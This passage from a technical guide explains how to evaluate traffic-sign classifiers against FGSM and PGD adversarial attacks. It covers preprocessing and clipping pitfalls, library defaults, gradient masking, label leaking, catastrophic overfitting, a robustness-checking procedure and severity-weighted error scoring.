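The largest of these changes is 255 times the smallest. The safest way to avoid the confusion is to make normalisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack only handles values between 0 and 1. Kim tells Torchattacks users to do this. Foolbox's example script *single_attack_pytorch_resnet18.py* achieves the same effect by passing the mean and standard deviation to a wrapper around the model. The standard deviations in that script are 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue, so a fixed step in normalised units would also change the three colours by different amounts.

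When normalisation is inside the model, backpropagation carries the gradient through it to the original pixel values. A tester who leaves normalisation outside still gets the right direction, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the gradient's sign, but gets the step size and the limits wrong. Other preprocessing, such as sharpening each crop's contrast or converting it to greyscale, can change the direction, so the gradient has to pass through those operations as well. Otherwise the attack targets an image that the classifier never receives. If the system resizes the crop, the tester can alter either the original crop or the resized array. The resized array is simpler to alter, but the crop is closer to what a camera supplies. Results from the two are not interchangeable, so the tester should record which was used in the test report.

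The list of budgets should begin at ε = 0, where the altered image should equal the original and the score should equal clean accuracy. If the score differs, something other than the attack is changing the images. One possible cause is clipping normalised images to the range 0 to 1. With a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, normalised values run from −1 to 1, so clipping turns everything darker than mid-grey into mid-grey. Accuracy may then collapse even at ε = 0, and someone who began at ε = 8 would attribute the drop to FGSM.

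The non-zero budgets should be closest together where accuracy falls fastest, usually within the first few grey levels for an undefended network. The Foolbox script uses twelve non-zero budgets on ImageNet photographs, but none between 0.01 and 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, or between about 3 and 26 grey levels. Someone testing a sign classifier with the same list would have no results at 4, 8 or 16 grey levels.

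The upper limit is the largest budget at which people can still read the signs. The tester should check readability on the smallest crops first. The budget also has a hard ceiling of ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, because at that value an attacker could turn every photograph into the same plain grey square, and no classifier could do better than guess.

### Clipping, rounding and re-running

After the step, some pixel values lie outside the range an image can hold. With ε = 8, a white value of 255 with a positive slope would go to 263, and clipping returns it to 255. Clipping can make the change smaller than ε for very bright and very dark pixels, and it means that white letters on a stop sign can only get darker. Without clipping, the classifier would receive values brighter than white, which no camera could supply.

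Rounding comes next, because an 8-bit file stores only whole numbers. If ε is 0.4 grey levels, a value of 200 becomes 200.4 in memory and returns to 200 when the program saves the image. The same happens to every other value, so the saved file is identical to the original photograph and the classifier gives its original answer. Any budget below half a grey level, or about 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale, is lost to rounding. A budget slightly above that limit grows to a full level. With ε = 0.6, for example, 200 becomes 200.6 and is saved as 201. Five of the twelve non-zero budgets in the Foolbox script are below half a level, and they can change the model's answer only because the script keeps the images in memory as unrounded numbers.

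Choosing ε in whole grey levels avoids most rounding problems, but some conversion functions drop the fraction instead of rounding, so a value that should be 208 but is stored as 207.99999 becomes 207. Resized photographs often contain fractional values before the attack. Rounding them afterwards can push a change slightly over ε, so the tester should round the resized image first and then attack it. The tester must also save the images in a lossless format such as PNG, because JPEG compression changes pixel values.

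The model should then classify the reloaded file, because that is what other people will receive as the test set. The Foolbox script shows a similar check in memory. It runs the model again on the altered images, using the library's "clipped" output, and prints the largest pixel change in each so that a tester can compare it with the intended budget. *Foolbox Attacks*, a documentation page for a wrapper around the library, explains that users get both raw and clipped images, and that only the clipped ones are sure to stay within ε.

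Each row of the results needs the image's identifier, the true label, and the model's label and confidence before and after the attack. Evaluators need the model's labels to weight errors by harm, since a column marked only right or wrong gives the accuracy but doesn't show whether a stop sign was read as "yield" or as "speed limit 80". They need the confidence values to work out later whether a safety monitor with a given threshold would have rejected the wrong answers.

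### What the libraries do by default

| Library | Default ε for FGSM | Label | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 0.3, in the units of the input | The model's prediction, unless the user passes labels | Only if the user sets a valid range |
| Foolbox | None; the user supplies one value or a list | The user supplies it | To the range the user declares |
| Torchattacks | 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale | The user supplies it | To 0 and 1 |

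The effect of the Toolbox's default ε of 0.3 depends on how the images are scaled. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is 76.5 grey levels, enough to badly distort the image of a small sign. On a scale from 0 to 255, it is less than a third of one grey level, so the saved test set would be a copy of the original and the classifier would look perfectly robust.

The ε values in old Foolbox scripts also need checking. In the version that the FAQ describes, ε was a fraction of the pixel range, so 0.1 meant 10% of the range whether pixel values ran to 1 or to 255. In Foolbox 3, a complete rewrite, ε is the absolute size of the change. On 0-to-255 images, an old setting of 0.1 now means a change of 0.1 grey levels instead of 25.5.

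Captum, a PyTorch library, does not clip pixels by default because its pixel limits are set to minus and plus infinity. It also treats any slope below 0.000001 as zero, which can leave pixels unchanged when the model is extremely confident. MindArmour gives ε as a proportion of the data range, with a default of 0.07, or about 18 grey levels. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.gradient_method* shows that the library's fast-gradient function limits Euclidean length by default, so it runs FGSM only if the user selects the max norm.

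The name of an attack function can be misleading. R+FGSM takes one gradient step, but the Torchattacks function called RFGSM takes ten by default, so a classifier's score against it belongs with the scores for iterative attacks.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation recommends that the model output raw class scores rather than probabilities, because raw scores make attacks more effective. Torchattacks uses PyTorch's cross-entropy function, which includes a softmax. If the model already ends in a softmax, the scores go through it twice, which flattens the loss and can weaken the attack.

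Writing the script is now the easy part of generating a test set. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents a written specification for four tests of medical prediction models, including FGSM, but no starting code. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs, at a total cost of $12 and $8 respectively. Agents running on GPT-4o completed 11 of 18, and one cause of failure was an arithmetic error in combining the results. The medical models used patient records instead of images, and the agents had to estimate gradients from a substitute model, so the task was no easier than testing a sign classifier. But the scoring rewarded agreement with the specification, and an agent would follow an instruction to use "ε = 0.10" just as faithfully if the specification omitted the scale.

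### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct images that the attack turns into errors. The first counts every image in the test set, and the second leaves out those that the model got wrong from the start. If no clean error becomes correct under attack, the two are linked by a simple formula:

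robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

When clean accuracy is close to 100%, robust accuracy is almost exactly 1 minus the attack success rate, and it makes little difference which one a report gives. At lower clean accuracy they can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Take two classifiers and 1,000 photographs:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 980 | 500 |
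| Correct after the attack | 490 | 450 |
| Robust accuracy | 49% | 45% |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 10% |

B gets more signs wrong than A with the attack and far more without it, even though its attack success rate makes it look five times as resistant. That rate is low mostly because B had already misclassified many of the harder images before the attack, which left only the easy ones to test the attack on.

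Robust accuracy alone doesn't show how much the attack reduced a classifier's accuracy. A third classifier might score 50% on clean images and 49% on FGSM images. Its robust accuracy would look the same as A's, even though the attack had almost no effect. A report should therefore give clean accuracy beside both measures at every ε.

In software, "success" has a looser meaning. The Foolbox script computes robust accuracy by subtracting the average of a success flag from 1. This works only because the flag is also true for images the model misclassified before the attack. A tester who reports that average as the attack success rate will count the model's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

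### A LISA test from 2025

Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, ran white-box FGSM and PGD attacks on American signs. They trained a small network with three convolutional layers for ten passes through the data, using all 47 LISA classes and images resized to 128 × 128 pixels. The table shows some of their results, with ε converted to grey levels in two ways.

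| ε as reported | Grey levels if normalised (SD 0.5) | Grey levels if on the 0-to-1 scale | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 84.93% | 84.93% |
| 0.05 | 6 | 13 | – | 12.40% |
| 0.10 | 13 | 26 | 17.26% | 5.19% |
| 0.20 | 26 | 51 | 11.26% | 4.21% |
| 0.30 | 38 | 77 | 9.48% | 4.21% |
| 0.60 | 77 | 153 | 7.29% | – |

The table needs two conversions because the paper never states the scale of ε. It also describes the normalisation inconsistently, first as a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 and later as zero mean and unit variance. The second description would normally mean dividing by the dataset's standard deviation, which the paper does not give. If that were 0.25, an ε of 0.10 would be about 6 grey levels. So the first FGSM result could describe a change that is hard to see or one that is obvious. The paper also never mentions clipping, and its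 FGSM formula does not include it.

The accuracies are robust accuracies over all test images. Because clean accuracy is only 84.93%, the choice between robust accuracy and attack success rate matters. Under FGSM at ε = 0.10, the model got 82.74% of the images wrong, but 15.07% were wrong before the attack. The attack success rate, which counts only images the model originally got right, was at least (84.93 − 17.26) / 84.93, or 79.7%. It would be higher if the attack corrected some of the clean errors, but the published totals don't show whether this happened. The same calculation gives at least 85.4% for PGD at 0.05 and at least 91.4% for FGSM at 0.60.

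Clean accuracy is also well below that of other networks on LISA. Khan and colleagues reported 99% with no attack, and LISA-CNN also does better, though on fewer classes. Rare classes and the short training run may explain part of the gap. A network that misclassifies about one sign in seven in ordinary photographs is a poor stand-in for the one in a production car.

The largest gap in the design is at small values of ε. Accuracy under FGSM falls from 84.93% to 17.26% between the first two values. Tadessa and colleagues write that accuracy drops rapidly "even at low ε values", but they did not run FGSM below 0.10. They also conclude that "modest perturbations" take accuracy below 10% under both attacks, but FGSM does this only at 0.30, which is 38 grey levels on one reading and 77 on the other.

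PGD covers some of the missing range. At a budget of 0.05, it left 12.40% of the images correctly classified, fewer than FGSM did at 0.10. The model therefore still classified at least 4.86% of the test images correctly after FGSM at 0.10, even though a smaller change was enough to make it misclassify them. The PGD result is the most informative in the paper because 0.05 is a change of no more than 13 grey levels, even if the budget refers to a 0-to-1 pixel scale. It is good evidence that this undefended network is easy to fool, though it doesn't give the accuracy at 1, 2 or 4 levels.

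The PGD results also have a flaw at large ε. The attack took ten steps of 0.02, so it could move a pixel value by at most 0.20 from where it started. If it started from the original image, as the formula in the paper suggests, then raising ε from 0.20 to 0.30 changed nothing, which would explain why both rows show 4.21%. The default settings in Torchattacks and Foolbox avoid this problem. Torchattacks takes ten steps of 2 grey levels with an ε of 8 grey levels, and Foolbox scales the step size with ε so that its 40 steps can always cover the full distance.

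It is doubtful that the images still count as adversarial examples at the largest budgets. Tadessa and colleagues acknowledge that the distortions become visible and "eventually semantically misleading". If ε is measured on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, ε = 0.60 lets a pixel value change by 153 out of 255 levels, enough to make a black letter lighter than mid-grey. The paper reports no check with human readers, and some of the errors behind the 7.29% figure may be on signs that a driver could not have read either.

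## When a high score on FGSM images is misleading

FGSM tries one altered image per photograph at each perturbation budget (ε). If the classifier gets that image wrong, the tester has found a real error, but a correct classification leaves the tester knowing almost nothing about the vast number of other images within the budget. Robust accuracy under FGSM is therefore only an upper limit on the share of photographs with no error anywhere in the budget, and the true share can be far lower. For example, one network described below scored 73.9% against a one-step attack and 1.5% against an iterative one.

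In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow, write that FGSM "was never intended to be a strong attack". It was meant to demonstrate that neural networks behave almost linearly. Carlini and colleagues advise testers never to use it as the only attack.

### How a single step misses an error

FGSM measures the slopes of the loss at the original photograph and then moves the full distance in one step. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, point out that many small steps reliably raise the loss, but one large step may not.

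Suppose a stop sign's probability of "stop" falls from 0.84 to 0.30 after a change of 3 grey levels in the FGSM direction, then climbs back to 0.70 at 8 levels. A test at ε = 8 uses only the 8-level image, so it overshoots the error at 3 levels and counts the sign as correct, even though that error is well within the budget. A tester can catch some of these cases without computing more gradients by counting a photograph as a failure if the classifier gets it wrong at any tested budget up to ε.

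That remedy does not help when FGSM changes the pixels in the wrong direction. Suppose that darkening the red face of the sign raises the loss for the first grey level and lowers it afterwards, while brightening the face lowers the loss briefly and then raises it steeply. FGSM darkens the face at every budget, so it never finds the error that brightening would cause. PGD can find it if its random start makes the face bright enough to be past the initial dip in loss.

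Some gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is normal, even for a sound network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD at ε = 8 grey levels. It scored 87.3% on clean photographs, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, so FGSM overstated its robustness by about ten points compared with twenty-step PGD.

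### Adversarial training with FGSM images

The largest gaps appear in networks that have met FGSM images during training. Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples against the network as it learns and trains on them with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the ordinary loss and the FGSM loss equal weight:

training loss = 0.5 · J(θ, x, y) + 0.5 · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y)), y)

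On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, adversarial training cut a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%. FGSM images computed on the original network produced a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the white-box attack did. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, so this reversal was an early hint that the white-box attack was missing some errors.

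Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a problem with two parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In adversarial training, an inner maximisation finds the most damaging change δ within the budget for each image, and an outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ to withstand it. FGSM training approximates the inner maximisation with a single gradient step. The optimiser can then lower the training loss either by making the classifier correct for every change within the budget or by shaping the loss surface so that one step no longer finds the damaging changes. The classifier scores high on an FGSM test in both cases.

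### The ImageNet result of 2016

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio ran the first large experiment with adversarial training in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet and replaced half of each batch of 32 photographs with one-step adversarial examples aimed at the least likely class. They drew a new perturbation size ε for each example, up to 16 grey levels, because networks trained at a single ε resisted only perturbations of that size.

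| Attack at ε = 16 grey levels | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step toward the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Repeated steps away from the true label | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Repeated steps toward the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The network lost less than four points of accuracy against the attack it had trained on, but it did no better than an undefended network against iterative attacks. The two iterative attacks also gave very different results, so a tester who ran only the first would have reported a robust accuracy of 23.2% when the true figure was at most 1.5%.

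These figures are a decade old, and nobody would now call that network robust. But the same thing still happens when a team trains and tests on one-step images. Three failures can produce a misleadingly high score, each with its own symptom.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients no longer point to its errors, so gradient attacks fail although the errors remain. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found it in the 2016 ImageNet network (*Ensemble Adversarial Training*, 2017).

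On the same 1,000 photographs, a single step reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached against an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% against the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the directions of the two attacks, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 in the ordinary network to 0.02 in the adversarially trained one. Shrinking gradients don't explain these drops, because the average gradient length was 0.17 in the adversarially trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one. The adversarially trained network's loss surface curved sharply very close to each photograph, so the slopes there were a poor guide to the surface a few grey levels away.

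Their remedy was the random start, R+FGSM, with the budget split equally between the random move and the gradient step. They used the version aimed at the least likely class, with a budget of 16/256 on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Attack | Error rate, ordinary Inception v3 | Error rate, adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random start, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
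| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The random start increased error on both networks, so an increase alone is not a sign of masking, but its size is informative. Error rose by 10 points on the ordinary network and 38 on the adversarially trained one. On the adversarially trained network, a random step followed by a gradient step also caused more errors than two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original photograph was a worse guide than a random direction.

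Transfer attacks showed the same fault. One-step images computed on other networks produced error rates of 35% to 36% on the adversarially trained network, compared with 26.6% for the white-box attack. Images computed on the adversarially trained network were weaker than others even against undefended networks. Adversarial training had weakened the attack itself, so an FGSM test set generated from a classifier with masked gradients is also a poor test for any other classifier.

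Tramèr and colleagues then tried ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the training attacks come from other, fixed networks whose gradients the new network cannot influence. One Inception v3 trained this way had a 43.3% error rate under the white-box one-step attack, compared with 26.6% for the earlier network. Under the strongest of a set of transfer attacks, its error rate was lower than the earlier network's, at 33.4% compared with 40.8%. An engineer who chose between the two by their white-box one-step error rates would have picked the network that was weaker against transfer attacks. Neither network withstood iterative white-box attacks.

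Adding a random start to FGSM in training does not guarantee that a network will resist stronger attacks. A handwritten-digit network trained on these R+FGSM images classified over 90% of R+FGSM images correctly, but only 18.0% of images made with twenty steps of PGD.

Masking can also make accuracy under PGD misleadingly high. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Guidance Through Surrogate*. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks from distant random starts and added label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct class from 100%. In the extreme version the target was 25%, with the rest spread over the nine wrong classes. Accuracy under twenty steps of PGD rose from 0% to about 75% as they increased the smoothing. The errors were still there, but PGD could not find them because the loss was so flat near the images. When they trained with ten attack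 steps instead of one, most of the effect disappeared. They warn that defences with this problem can pass the usual checks for masking, including the comparison of one-step with iterative attacks.

### Label leaking

In a second experiment, Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested an Inception v3 with plain FGSM, which pushes each image away from its true label. The network did better on the attacked photographs than on the originals:

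| | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Trained and tested with steps toward the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

An attack can make photographs easier to classify only if it adds information. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and its single step is simple enough that a network can learn to recognise its traces. For example, when FGSM moves an image of a "speed limit 80" sign one step away from its correct class, it may leave a faint pattern typical of that class. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. By their definition, an image's label has leaked if the model correctly classifies the adversarial version made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it.

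Label leaking is apparent when accuracy on FGSM images is higher than on clean images, or when it rises as ε grows. Smaller leaks can go unnoticed. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the 2014 digit network and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, too few to outweigh the errors the attack caused.

Computing the perturbation from the model's own prediction instead of the true label prevents label leaking, because the perturbation can then reveal only what the model already predicted. Steps toward the least likely class also avoid leaking. Iterative attacks do too, probably because their perturbations are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues advise against evaluating robustness with any one-step method that uses the true label. However, label leaking is minor for a classifier that never trained on adversarial examples, and using the true label keeps the attack from accidentally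 correcting the classifier's mistakes. If the training history includes FGSM images, or is unknown, the tester should run both versions and compare the results.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden collapse during one-step adversarial training. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD falling to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly.

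Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the event in detail. Pan trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. In a single epoch, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, but the network went on resisting FGSM. Across three runs the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches:

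| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity of FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Every metric that a team would normally watch during training improved or stayed steady. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, but each step was only 2/255, so an attack starting from the original image could use at most three quarters of the perturbation budget. A weak iterative attack can therefore be as misleading as FGSM.

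Pan explains the collapse as the weights drifting in a direction that barely changes the training loss. Along a straight line from a robust set of weights to a collapsed one, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while accuracy under PGD fell by about 70% or more. Because the loss hardly changes, training doesn't correct the drift. The FGSM step becomes harmless, and the network is then effectively training on clean images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. In this account, the network overfits to the perturbation as a trigger, which is closer to label leaking than to a harmless step. The difference matters to testers because a harmless perturbation leaves accuracy at the clean level, while one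 that carries information about the label can raise it higher.

The two attack directions began to diverge only 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, which is too little warning for checks made once per epoch. Photographs the network had classified by the narrowest margins tended to fail first. Vivek and Babu suggest watching the gap between the losses on FGSM and PGD images. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, this gap was small early in training and large by the end. They also found that the finished network's FGSM loss did not rise steadily with ε, whereas the FGSM loss of a network trained with PGD did.

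Among the remedies researchers have tried, *SORA* lists random starts, stronger random noise, penalties that keep gradients aligned across the budget, and changes to the step size. Pan's remedy keeps a running average of the weights and returns to it whenever accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this reset, and none collapsed with it. The reset needs a base training method designed to suit it and fails with plain FGSM training.

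### A checking procedure

The following checks separate a robust classifier from one that merely survives FGSM. They draw mainly on the guide by Carlini and colleagues.

1. Run FGSM at every budget from ε = 0 upwards and plot accuracy against ε.
2. Run white-box PGD at the same budgets. The number of steps times the step size should exceed ε. Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. At ε = 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale this usually happens in under 1,000 steps, and sometimes in under 100.
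3. Repeat PGD from at least ten random starts, and keep the most damaging image found at any step.
4. Raise ε until the error rate under PGD approaches 100%.
5. Compute adversarial examples on an ordinary network with the same design and training data, and on an adversarially trained one, then run the classifier on both sets.
6. Run an attack that uses no gradients, such as the Boundary Attack, which needs only the classifier's final label.
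7. Run AutoAttack, a package from 2020 that applies several different attacks and does not ask the user to choose a step size.
8. Count a photograph as robust only if the classifier gets it right under every attack.

The large budgets in step 4 test the attack, since even people cannot read images changed that much. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM, although an attacker can already turn every photograph plain grey at ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. FGSM is a poor choice for this step because it can overshoot. When the budget doubled from 8 to 16 grey levels, the ordinary ImageNet network of 2016 became slightly more accurate under the one-step attack, rising from 27.2% to 29.5%.

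| What the tester observes | What it usually indicates |
|---|---|
| Accuracy at ε = 0 differs from clean accuracy | A fault in preprocessing or clipping |
| FGSM accuracy is above clean accuracy | Label leaking |
| PGD accuracy is above FGSM accuracy | A faulty PGD attack: too few steps, or steps of the wrong size |
| PGD accuracy is far below FGSM accuracy | Gradient masking, or a strongly curved loss surface |
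| FGSM accuracy jumps during training while PGD accuracy collapses | Catastrophic overfitting |
| A random start adds far more errors than it does on an ordinary network | Masking close to the photographs |
| Transferred images or gradient-free attacks beat white-box PGD | Masking that also defeats PGD |
| AutoAttack finds many more errors than PGD | A PGD attack that is too weak or has become stuck |
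| PGD error falls as ε grows, or levels off well below 100% | A faulty attack, or masking |

For comparison, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of 2017 easily passes the transfer check. Its accuracy against seven-step PGD was 50.0% in a white-box attack, 64.2% when the images were generated using an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they were generated using an ordinary network.

Steps 2 and 3 take a lot of computation. A hundred steps from ten starts on the 12,630 GTSRB test images require 12.6 million gradient calculations, a thousand times as many as FGSM. Testing a random sample of 1,000 images instead would give a result accurate to within about three percentage points if the images were independent. The result would be somewhat less precise for GTSRB, where many images show the same physical sign.

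Passing every check doesn't prove that a classifier is robust. Carlini and colleagues say their list of checks is neither necessary nor sufficient, and Naseer and colleagues' label-smoothing network shows why. Only formal verification can prove that no perturbation within the budget will make the classifier mislabel a given photograph.

### Two evaluations that needed the checks

John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, tested three standard networks with FGSM, PGD and random noise, at budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. They conclude that MobileNet resists attacks on handwritten digits well. Its lowest accuracy was 10.22% under FGSM but 69.62% under PGD. PGD at the largest budget should have reduced accuracy at least as far as FGSM did, so their PGD attack probably had too few steps or steps that were too small. The 10.22% is the better estimate of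 its accuracy under attack, and is about what guessing among ten digits would give.

Other entries in their results point to a second fault. DenseNet scored 88.37% on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, but its best score at any noise budget was 50.76%. Random noise with a budget of 0.001, a quarter of a grey level on the 0-to-1 scale, should have almost no effect. Something else probably changed the images, and a run at ε = 0 would have revealed it. On two of the four datasets, DenseNet's lowest and highest scores under noise also match those under FGSM to two decimal places, which suggests that the results of two runs got mixed up. A reader can find all of this by comparing the published tables, without access to the code.

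The second case is Sabre, a published defence. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), fixing one line of its code was enough to break it. In Sabre's original evaluation, iterative attacks had not outperformed one-step attacks. In a reply printed with the critique, Sabre's developers say that iterative attacks would do better if they perturbed only images that the model still classified correctly. This may well be true, since further steps can carry an image that already fools the model back across the decision boundary. But this is a flaw in the attack, and a tester can avoid it by keeping the most damaging image from any step. The developers also say that gradient-free attacks lay outside the defence's threat model, the kinds of attacker it set out to resist. Excluding those attacks would remove one of the best checks for masking.

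### Current practice

Evaluators in 2026 treat PGD as the minimum and AutoAttack as the usual standard for a final score. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared over twenty fast adversarial training methods using PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack, and CR, an attack from 2025. They trained each network three times from different random seeds and reported both the average and the spread.

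Their results show why they warn that PGD alone may overestimate robustness. On CIFAR-10, a one-step training method called LIET scored 55.97% under fifty steps of PGD, while PGD training with averaged weights scored 54.17%. Under AutoAttack, LIET fell behind, scoring 49.99% to PGD training's 50.49%. That difference is only half a point, but both methods scored several points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

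A method called ELLE is a starker example. Its three runs averaged 47.19% under fifty-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 8.82 points, and 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27. At least one run must therefore have scored below 18% against AutoAttack, though none can have scored below 34% against PGD. A team whose only training run produced such a network could have released it as moderately robust if they had tested it only with PGD.

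These benchmarks use small photographs of animals and vehicles, and a sign classifier may behave differently. But the 2025 LISA results show the same ordering, with PGD at half the budget doing more damage than FGSM.

### Where FGSM is still useful

FGSM remains a good first screen because each error it causes is a real failure of the classifier. If accuracy drops to 20% under FGSM with perturbations small enough that people can still read the signs, the tester knows that the classifier isn't robust and can postpone attacks that need more compute. A high score only means that the tester should run those attacks next.

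FGSM also suits regression testing, in which a team runs the same quick test on each new version of its software. The team should recompute the images for each version to keep the attack white-box. A sudden drop or rise in accuracy under FGSM deserves investigation. Catastrophic overfitting would look like an improvement, so the team should also run PGD on a few hundred photographs for every version trained on adversarial examples.

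FGSM images are also useful in transfer attacks. Kurakin and colleagues computed images on one Inception v3, kept those that fooled it at ε = 16 grey levels, and tested them on a second Inception v3 with different starting weights. The second network misclassified 56% of the FGSM images, compared with 13% of the images made by repeated steps toward the least likely class. The repeated-step attack, though stronger, probably fitted its images to the first network's weights.

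FGSM is used most actively today in training. In the comparison by Pan and Yao, LIET's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 came within half a point of the best PGD training, and LIET took 2,605 seconds instead of 7,027. Plain FGSM training reached only 37.28%, and probably got that high only because the benchmark keeps the version of the network with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. A team that chose by accuracy under FGSM instead could keep a version from after its accuracy under PGD had collapsed.

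## Scoring errors by harm and testing backup components

Robust accuracy weights every error equally, however dangerous. A car that misreads a 30 km/h sign as 80 may speed through a village, while one that mistakes a school-crossing sign for a cycle-crossing sign should still slow down. Two classifiers with the same robust accuracy can therefore differ greatly in the harm they would cause.

The same problem affects tests of backup components, such as extra classifiers that vote on the label, or safety monitors, which reject a classifier's unreliable-looking outputs at run time. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) note in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* that tests of classification monitors usually count every misclassification as equally bad for safety.

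### A severity matrix for traffic signs

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a long-established engineering method. A team lists the ways a system can fail, then rates how likely and how harmful each failure is. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, applied it to GTSRB at the University of Tsukuba. For every pair of true sign and wrong answer, they chose a severity level of 0, 1 or 2, and gave the levels scores of 0, 1 and 10. Some of their ratings:

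| True sign | Classifier's answer | Severity score |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | Speed limit 80 | 10 |
| Speed limit 70 | Speed limit 80 | 1 |
| Speed limit 60 | Stop | 10 |
| Stop | Speed limit 60 | 10 |
| Stop | Danger | 0 |
| Stop | Go right | 0 |

Most of these are easy to defend. A car that stops suddenly on a 60 km/h road may be as dangerous as one that drives through a stop sign. The last row is harder to defend, because a car that turns right without stopping could pull out in front of other traffic. Anyone who borrows a severity matrix should check each row, because a zero removes that mistake from the score.

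The matrix gives a risk score and a safety score:

risk = (10 × severe errors + 1 × minor errors) / number of images

safety = 1 / (1 + risk)

Gao and colleagues ran their attacks on half of the GTSRB test images (6,315 images). With FGSM at ε = 0.03, AlexNet made 52 severe errors and 196 minor ones. Each severe error counts ten times as much as a minor one, so the risk was (10 × 52 + 196) / 6,315 = 0.113, and the safety score was 1 / (1 + 0.113), or 89.8%. On clean images, AlexNet made 33 severe and 154 minor errors, for a safety score of 92.9%.

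The error counts are more informative than either percentage. FGSM lowered AlexNet's accuracy by only 1.3 points, from 94.28% to 92.95%, which is about 84 extra mistakes, but severe errors rose by more than half. Under attack, severe errors made up about 12% of AlexNet's mistakes and 73% of its risk, while nearly 200 other mistakes had a severity of 0 and so did not add to the risk.

The safety score weights errors by severity, so it should not be read as a probability. A classifier would score 50% if it made a minor error on every image, and 9% if it made a severe error on every image. It would score 100% if it got every sign wrong in ways the matrix rates as harmless. A test report should therefore give the number of errors at each severity level as well as the score.

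The score also depends on how often each sign appears in the test set. Speed-limit signs are so common in GTSRB that mistakes on them dominate the total. To estimate risk on a particular road network, a tester can calculate the average severity for each type of sign, then weight the averages by how often vehicles meet those signs.

### Severe errors under FGSM and PGD

Gao and colleagues attacked two other networks as well, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. Their PGD attack took ten steps of 0.006 from a random start. At ε = 0.03, the results were:

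| Network | Attack | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | None | 94.28% | 33 | 154 | 92.88% |
| AlexNet | FGSM | 92.95% | 52 | 196 | 89.82% |
| AlexNet | PGD | 46.90% | 539 | 2,053 | 45.90% |
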